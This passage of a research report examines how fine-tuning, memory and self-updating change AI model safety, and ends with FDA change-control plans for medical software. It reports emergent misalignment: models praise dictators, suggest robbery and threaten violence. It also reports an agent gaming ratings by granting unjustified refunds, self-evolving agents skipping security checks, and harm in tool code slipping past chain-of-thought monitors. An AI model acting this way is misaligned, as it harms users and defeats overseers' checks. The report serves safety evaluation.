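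A hundred harmless examples can also leave safety intact. In a control experiment, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the model's harmfulness score barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.00. This may be because the experiment used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protects refusals when there is little new data, though less so when there is more. The two experiments also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to LoRA.

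### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Weaker refusals do harm only when somebody asks for something dangerous, but a model with emergent misalignment gives malicious answers even to harmless questions. This report discussed emergent misalignment earlier as a result of reward hacking, but Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in fine-tuned models, in February 2025. *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

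*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. The paper reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% is probably the better estimate, because the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers.

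Two control data sets helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on nearly the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the prompts presented the code as material for a security course. The broad change therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote the answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then found the effect well beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight data sets made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they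 are harder for developers to spot when screening data.

These data sets were synthetic and deliberately wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Which models change

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They prompted the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but threatened the other person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

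GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one. A developer who repeats an update with the same data but a different random seed therefore can't assume that the earlier test result still holds.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models, each trained on 13 data sets. These results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other study had 70 billion.

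Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on questions outside the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. The average scores across all data sets and behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

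Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA changed too little of it to have much effect. Its score is good evidence that these 13 updates were harmless, but weaker evidence that the model would withstand another training method.

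A single misalignment rate can also fail to show the change. On Betley's eight questions, the insecure-code models in this study scored 0.00 on average, even though their discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale above. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

### Why narrow data can have broad effects

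One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and bad answers in the training data strengthen its imitation of a malicious one, which then affects its answers on every topic. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o's internal activity and found a feature, which they named "toxic persona", that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

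Nadaf found similar evidence in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He identified a small set of persona-related directions in its internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona-related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked learning more generally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between words) were the same in every fine-tuned model, which adds some support for a common mechanism.

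A rival explanation is that some weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour, whatever the data imply about their author. One of Nadaf's own results fits the persona explanation poorly. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the supposedly harmless educational version, the reverse of Betley's result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect depends heavily on surface features of the data.

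I think the persona explanation has the better evidence for GPT-4o. Nadaf set out to test both explanations, but only on that one Qwen model, and his results are mixed. If implied intent causes the problem, developers can look for it in their data before training, but if the change is a by-product, a data set that looks innocent may still cause it.

### Stopping early and repairing afterwards

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI does not give customers such checkpoints of GPT-4o, but fine-tuning the model at a much lower learning rate reduced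 its misalignment by 76.5%.

A checkpoint counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code, so one that was slightly worse could still pass. The comparison also leaves out any harm caused by training on secure code, which a risk estimate has to include.

Early stopping worked less well for fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models in that experiment misaligned. The misalignment appeared early in training, and stopping before it began left every model with less than 90% of its task performance.

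Further training can quickly repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on harmless examples, and found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the resulting misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reports similarly fast recoveries but attributes them largely to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A repaired model therefore also needs retesting after its next update.

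### Methods against forgetting

Researchers on continual learning have long tried to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusing harmful requests as the old task and apply several of their methods:

- **Replay** mixes examples of the old task into the new data. A variant called dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old model's raw output scores for these examples and trains the new model to match them.
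- **Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. It adds λ/2 × F × (w − w₀)² to the training loss for each weight, where w₀ is the old value, w the new one, F an estimate of the weight's importance and λ the overall strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with F = 10 costs a hundred times as much as moving one with F = 0.1 by the same amount.
- **Gradient projection** restricts the direction of each update. If a step would increase the error on stored safety examples, the method removes the part of the step that does so and keeps the rest.
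- **Distillation on the new data** trains the model to keep its internal state close to that of the safe version while it learns the new task. It needs no stored safety examples.

Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on maths or code. They measured how often it complied with harmful requests and how well it did the new task:

| Method | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
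|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Distillation | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

EWC did worst at preserving safety, and it also ruined much of the code training. EWC constrains the weights, and a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, whereas the other methods constrain what the model does or how its error changes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier work in which even freezing the parameters linked to safety did not keep the model safe.

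Restricting the direction of updates can also fail. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning may start out in directions that do not affect safety and then curve into directions that do. A rule that sets the forbidden directions only at the start could miss this. Gradient projection checks the direction at every step, which may be why it did well here.

### Three tasks in six orders

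Most deployed language models do not learn continuously, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the closest evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tune several times in a row. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They tried all six possible orders and after every task tested the model on 240 harmful requests. Llama complied with this share of them:

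| Order of tasks | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

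The rate ended well above its starting level in every order. On average, Llama's rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and that of Mistral, which was much less safe to begin with, rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

The effect of a task depended on what came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by less than five points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points when it came last. In both models, code training raised the rate when it came first and lowered it when it came last. So a developer who tests an update on the original model can't assume it will change the rate by the same amount, or even in the same direction, after other updates.

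Ruellan and Benavides-Prado prevented the damage with replay, adding 500 safety examples to each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. Averaged over three task orders, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%, from its original 52.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore improve safety considerably if the data include safety examples. But Mistral also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0%.

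When they instead trained Mistral only to match the original model's output scores on the 500 examples, it refused 18.1% of the harmless requests but complied with 46.7% of the harmful ones. This method preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults, so it suits a model that was already safe, such as Llama, whose compliance with harmful requests stayed at 4.9%.

Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without these methods, so a company that tested its model only on those tasks would have missed both the lost refusals and the unnecessary ones.

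### Why the size of an update is a poor trigger

These experiments suggest that developers would miss many important changes if, to save effort, they reassessed a model only after updates that used many examples or a lot of computing power.

All six task orders used the same 15,000 examples, yet Llama's final rate of harmful compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained both models on code alone, using 5,000 examples split into three instalments. Harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, compared with average rises of 16.6 and 27.7 for the mixed tasks, so training on a third of the data led to roughly the same increase.

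Alssum and colleagues found an even larger contrast. Llama-2 complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 maths problems, but with 6.2% after ordinary fine-tuning to classify 5,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The maths answers are longer, which may explain part of the gap. But 10,000 programming examples did less damage than the 5,000 maths problems, so length and quantity can't fully explain the differences.

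All these updates use very little computing power. A set of 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains 2.5 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, six million times as many, so the update would hardly count towards a threshold based on the compute used to build the model.

A safer rule is to run at least a short safety test after every change to the weights. By the formula used for Composer, about 45 harmful requests per version are enough to detect a large rise like Llama-2's, from 0.3% to 16.1%. Detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.45% would take about 26,000, so the short test can't replace a full assessment at longer intervals.

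The test has to cover more than refusals, since emergent misalignment shows up in answers to harmless questions, and it needs to be repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprisingly large differences in safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers, which automatic judges rate unreliably, and that the choice of benchmark or judge can change the conclusion.

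Developers can also look for warning signs inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature sometimes rose before their tests showed any misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This could help developers choose which questions to test first.

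A change in the training method should also trigger reassessment, even if the data stay the same. Qi and colleagues got different harm rates when they trained on the same data with different settings. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that when a system revises how it learns, the tests and safeguards for later updates need to be reassessed. For a model that trains continuously, a developer could run the short test on a schedule and compare each result with that of a fixed earlier version, as with Composer.

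## Agents that change through memory and context, without retraining

An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, so a developer who tests the model after every weight update can still miss important changes. For example, a customer-service agent that saves the note "refunds lead to good ratings" may then approve refunds it would previously have refused.

### How the same weights produce different behaviour

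A language model's output depends on its weights and on its context, which is the text it can read at that moment. In an agent, much of this text comes from earlier work:

- **Long contexts** contain everything that has happened in the current run, including the agent's own earlier actions.
- **Stored memories** are notes about users and past jobs, which the software puts back into the context when they seem relevant.
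- **Tools and skills** are programs or written procedures that the agent made for one job and reuses in others.
- **Standing instructions** are files that the agent reads at the start of every job. Some agents can edit these files themselves.

A self-evolving agent updates one or more of these from its own experience, and some also retrain their weights.

In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described an early version of the problem, which they called in-context reward hacking. For example, an agent that writes social media posts and sees how much engagement they get may make its next posts more provocative. Engagement rises and the posts become more toxic, although nobody has retrained the model.

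### What a test with an empty memory measures

A test that starts every run with an empty memory measures only how the agent behaves before it has saved any notes. After release, each customer's agent saves its own notes, so a product with a million users may soon have a million slightly different policies.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance to measure how much memory can affect an agent's behavior. Each case combined a new request with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

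None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without the histories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. By the rule of three, 40 cases with no unsafe action support an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure probability, but only for an agent with no history. The 60% figure is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the histories to tempt the models.

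Shao and colleagues let a simulated customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the logs make the cause of the collapse fairly clear.

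### Long runs and inherited histories

An agent can also change within a single run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit the assigned goal and the pressured one puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

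With a simple instruction to maximise profit, the agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly when the prompt included a few more sentences saying that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

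To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour rather than losing track of a distant instruction, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

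Newer models resist this pressure better when they start a run themselves. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

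A company that upgrades the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's history can't rely on a test of the new model alone.

### Ordinary experience and weaker refusals

The histories in these experiments contained misleading feedback or a competing goal, but ordinary work can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent solve standard programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies that it had learned. In a separate experiment, they let software optimise an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it produces and combines answers. They tested both agents with requests for harmful code:

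| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful harmful requests before | Successful harmful requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

(The two agents used different models, which is why their starting rates differ.)

The optimised workflow generated three solutions and combined them into one answer, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution. This looked harmless, and it is sensible for ordinary programming tasks, but when the request is for malicious code, it selects the most damaging version.

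An agent that reuses a tool it wrote can carry a flaw from one task to the next. For example, it might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. In 25 pairs of tasks like this, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. This rate alone does not show that reuse made the agents less safe, because a new program written for the second task might have had the same flaw.

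The kind of experience also affects how safely an agent acts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that records of carrying out harmful tasks made agents more likely to act unsafely, while records of refusals made them safer but less useful on harmless tasks. Researchers had found a similar trade-off when they added refusals to Mistral's training data.

### Users' claims in later conversations

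*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents save users' doubtful claims and rely on them later. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", the practice of cataloguing and keeping everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent's guide tells them to catalogue every item.

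The benchmark has 1,600 such tasks, and Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After the first chat, they erased the conversation but kept the agent's notes, then asked three neutral questions in a new chat. An AI judge scored whether the agent sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. A run counts as failed on one of these four faults if any of its three answers shows it, and the reported failure rate is the average of the four faults' rates.

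The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so some of this gap could arise because they may have saved the claims they found most convincing. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the failure rate was still 28.4 percentage points higher when the agent had saved the claim.

Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But a saved claim raised the rate proportionally more in the newest models (from 16.8% to 40.8%) than in their predecessors (from 47.3% to 75.9%). A test that never lets the agent save anything would therefore miss a larger share of the risk in newer models than in older ones.

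Agents also changed the claims as they saved them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure, with more authority than the user had given it. In 25%, the agent left out that the claim came from the user.

### Better at tasks, less safe later

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared self-evolving agents with copies that never updated themselves. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent completed five tasks and could update its instructions, memory or tools after each one. Das and colleagues then switched off further updates and ran five safety tests. They used three models, which gives 720 tests in total:

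| Measure | Agent without updates | Agent after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the 720 tests | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Safety failures in the 720 tests | 0% | 43.9% |
| Safety failures in all 3,435 candidate tasks tried | 24.3% | 32.2% |

The second row exaggerates the difference because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the updated agent failed and the unchanged one passed. The last row is a fairer comparison because it includes the candidate tests they discarded, although these also came from a search for failures. Even in that row, the updates raised the failure rate by about a third.

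The updates also appear to have prevented some failures. In 242 of the 3,435 pairs, only the unchanged agent failed, compared with 514 in which only the updated agent failed.

Updates to tools led to failures in 55.8% of 240 tests, compared with 38.8% for updates to instructions and 37.1% for updates to memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid personal data only when asked, rather than by default.

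### Testing an agent that has a past

To estimate risk in actual use, developers need to start their tests from the kinds of memory that deployed agents have. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) runs a fixed set of tests on read-only copies of an agent's memory, saved after different amounts of use. Fixed tests help separate the effect of memory from the effect of changing tasks, since an email agent may fail more often in its sixth month simply because it receives different emails. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) also starts its tests from a saved state, and it discards whatever the agent writes during them so that the tests do not become part of the agent's memory.

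Developers also need to sample many memories. Suppose one in 100 customers' agents has stored a dangerous rule. A developer would have to sample about 300 agents' memories for a 95% chance of finding at least one with the rule. Running thousands of tests on a single memory would not increase that chance. Real memories contain private information, so many developers would have to simulate them and might miss unusual ones.

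Tests should cover the whole agent. Pu and colleagues recommend checking each update in the configuration people will use, including the agent's memory, tool rules and workflow.

A simple rule would be to reassess an agent's risk after a set number of new or changed notes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives some support for this. It describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its own notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the agent did worse than with no memory, and the harm depended on how much it had written, not on any single bad entry. However, this rule would not have triggered a reassessment of the refund agent, whose behaviour changed after one high rating. Developers could therefore also run a short test whenever an agent adds a tool or edits its standing instructions.

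### The behavioural drift statistic

A retest produces results for two versions of the agent, and the developer needs a way to compare them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deploying language models, propose a simple statistic. The developer gives both versions the same fixed requests and records the type of each outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. The behavioural drift D is the share of requests for which the type differs:

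D = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)],

where g(x) and h(x) are the outcome types that the old and new versions choose for request x.

Suppose a developer tests a customer-service agent on 1,000 requests, before and after a month of new memories:

| Old outcome | New outcome | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | The same type | 960 |
| Passed to a person | Refund approved | 22 |
| Refund approved | Passed to a person | 14 |
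| Answered | Declined | 4 |

D is 40/1,000, or 4%. Approved refunds rose by only eight, so the approval rate alone would not have revealed most of the changed decisions.

D can also limit how much the failure probability may have changed since an old risk estimate. Suppose the failure is approving a refund that company policy forbids. A request can then change from safe to failed only if its outcome type changes, so the failure probability can differ between the versions by at most D. This bound resembles T × e, but D is measured over whole runs instead of single decisions, so it does not have to be multiplied by the number of steps. If none of 1,000 independent requests changed type, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on D.

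The statistic has several blind spots:

- **Changed content.** Abbas and colleagues point out that D misses a change in an answer's content if the outcome type stays the same. The decluttering guide counts as an answer whether it gives good advice or repeats the user's claim, so D could be zero while this kind of failure becomes much more common.
- **Direction and severity.** D rises when an update fixes mistakes as well as when it causes them, and it counts a needless refusal the same as an unauthorised payment. Someone has to inspect the changed cases.
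- **Chance.** Many agents choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same version can differ. In the *SEABench* experiment, the paired agents had different safety results in 22% of cases, although the failure rate rose by only 8 points. Running the old version twice would show how much of such a difference is chance.
- **Missing requests.** A fixed set can't reveal changes on requests unlike those it contains. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend adding a fresh set of different requests at each update.
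- **Slow change.** The statistic compares consecutive versions, so small changes can add up unnoticed. As with Composer, the developer should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one.

Abbas and colleagues do not test the statistic on a real system or say how large D must be to require a full reassessment. They treat any value above zero as identifying requests to inspect.

### Is memory easier to repair than weights?

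Developers can correct or delete a stored note, and they can also run the same agent with and without it and compare the results. Making that comparison for one training example would usually mean training the model again.

Mao and colleagues tested several repairs on the model MiniMax-M3. In one, the user used two messages to ask the agent to correct or delete the saved claim. With Hermes-Agent, this lowered the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9%, about the rate in runs where the agent had saved nothing. Simply taking back the claim in conversation helped less.

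But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the two messages. The agent may have added corrections and left the original claims in place. If so, a claim could regain its influence when the agent next shortens its notes and drops the correction.

Another option is to keep the notes but tell the agent to treat every one as unverified. This lowered MiniMax-M3's failure rate more than editing the notes did. A similar instruction raised the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

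Even after inspecting a note, a developer does not know how the agent will use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can find the right memory and still treat an opinion as evidence or apply a preference where it does not belong. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that agents relied substantially on memories that were out of date or no longer valid.

Tools are even harder to inspect. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought and blocks suspicious outputs. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed updates to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed updates to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is in the tool's code.

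Bad information can also spread before anyone deletes it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a contaminated benchmark led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the system evolved further on a clean benchmark.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is hard to prove that a memory repair worked. One successful attempt shows that a bad memory can cause harm, but a repair has to cover every place where the memory or something derived from it could affect the agent again. They found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists checks after deletion as a gap in current methods.

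Restoring a complete earlier state avoids the search for copies. This is memory's clearest advantage over weights, provided the developer has regularly saved versions of the notes, tools and instructions. A log of when and why each one changed would help the developer find the last safe version.

Restoring that version also erases everything useful the agent has learned since, as restoring an old checkpoint does. It does not recall emails or reverse refunds the agent has already sent. If the agent saved its bad rule in a shared document, the agent may read the rule again. The refund agent could also relearn the rule from customers if they kept giving high ratings for unjustified refunds.

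## Medical devices: approving future updates in advance

The developer of a refund agent can decide when to retest the agent and which changes to accept. Manufacturers of medical software in the United States have less freedom. If a change could significantly affect how safe or effective a device is, the manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before releasing the change. This keeps the evidence up to date, but it is slow for software that manufacturers want to retrain whenever they have more data.

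A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA authorises the plan together with the original device, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress added it to the law on medical devices in December 2022. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that plans are optional and that the law allows them for every type of device.

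Much of this software reads a scan or a heartbeat and passes a result to a doctor or nurse, rather than acting on its own. Its policy is the rule that turns the input into the result. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness that it correctly clears. If a missed illness counts as a failure, the failure probability for an ill patient is one minus the sensitivity.

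### What goes into a plan

FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title, which took its definition of AI from an executive order by President Biden and cited his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The FDA Group (2025), a consultancy, reports in its newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy, and mentions no other change. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the new version still sets out what a plan must include and when a change needs a new application.

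Both versions divide a plan into the same three parts, which the December 2024 text explains in detail.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving results for a group of patients already in the intended population. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a tool for doctors into one for patients.

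The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. The manufacturer must keep the test data away from the developers and set the pass criteria in advance. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The protocol should also describe how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device after release. FDA suggests considering when to return to an earlier version.

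The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the original device with versions that each have only one change, then covers how the changes interact and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

### From a planned change to a release

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to answer two questions:

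1. Does the plan list this change?
2. Did the manufacturer make and test it as the protocol prescribes, and did it meet the criteria?

If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the protocol, the manufacturer documents the update in its own records and releases it. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply. A change that the plan does not list may be too minor to need an application. But if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer departed from the protocol, a new application will usually be necessary, because plans contain only changes that would have needed one without the plan.

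The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the software as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding what the right answer is) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even though the retraining may well have improved the software.

Releasing such a version anyway generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

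Under a plan, FDA reviews the test for future updates before anyone knows the results. The manufacturer then runs the test itself, and FDA does not intend to re-examine these updates when the manufacturer next applies for something else. The safety of later versions therefore depends on how good the test protocol was and how faithfully the manufacturer followed it. This is still stricter than UN Regulation 156 for car software, which does not require manufacturers to agree numerical limits with the authority first.

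### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One of FDA's scenarios concerns intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the false alarm rate has to fall significantly, while sensitivity has to stay within a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the baseline (here, the original device) a new version may be and still pass.

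FDA leaves the numbers open, so suppose that the original detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on recordings of 1,000 episodes:

| | Retrained version detects it | Retrained version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original detects it** | 875 | 25 |
| **Original misses it** | 20 | 80 |

The original version detects 900 episodes and the retrained version 895, a loss of 0.5 points in sensitivity. The uncertainty comes only from the 45 episodes on which the versions disagree, and the 95% confidence interval for the change is −1.8 to +0.8 points. Even the lower end is within the 3-point margin, so the retrained version passes on sensitivity. If its false alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release it.

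With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would run from −3.4 to +2.4 points, so the retrained version would fail even though the measured loss is the same. As in the safe policy improvement tests described earlier, a manufacturer with too little data has to keep the old version.

In a variant of the scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan does not mention prediction and includes no way to test it, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

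### Automatic updates and updates for one hospital

FDA's guidance also covers continuous learning, which it defines as changes that software makes automatically, with no person reviewing each one. The guidance sets no separate standard for these changes, and the agency will consider plans that include them case by case. It acknowledges that such plans are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers define limits on how far automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss these updates with the agency before submitting an application.

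The main difficulty is probably getting enough test data. If the patient monitor retrained itself every night and used 1,000 new episodes for each test, it would need 365,000 episodes a year. Reusing the same episodes would gradually fit the system to those patients, so FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

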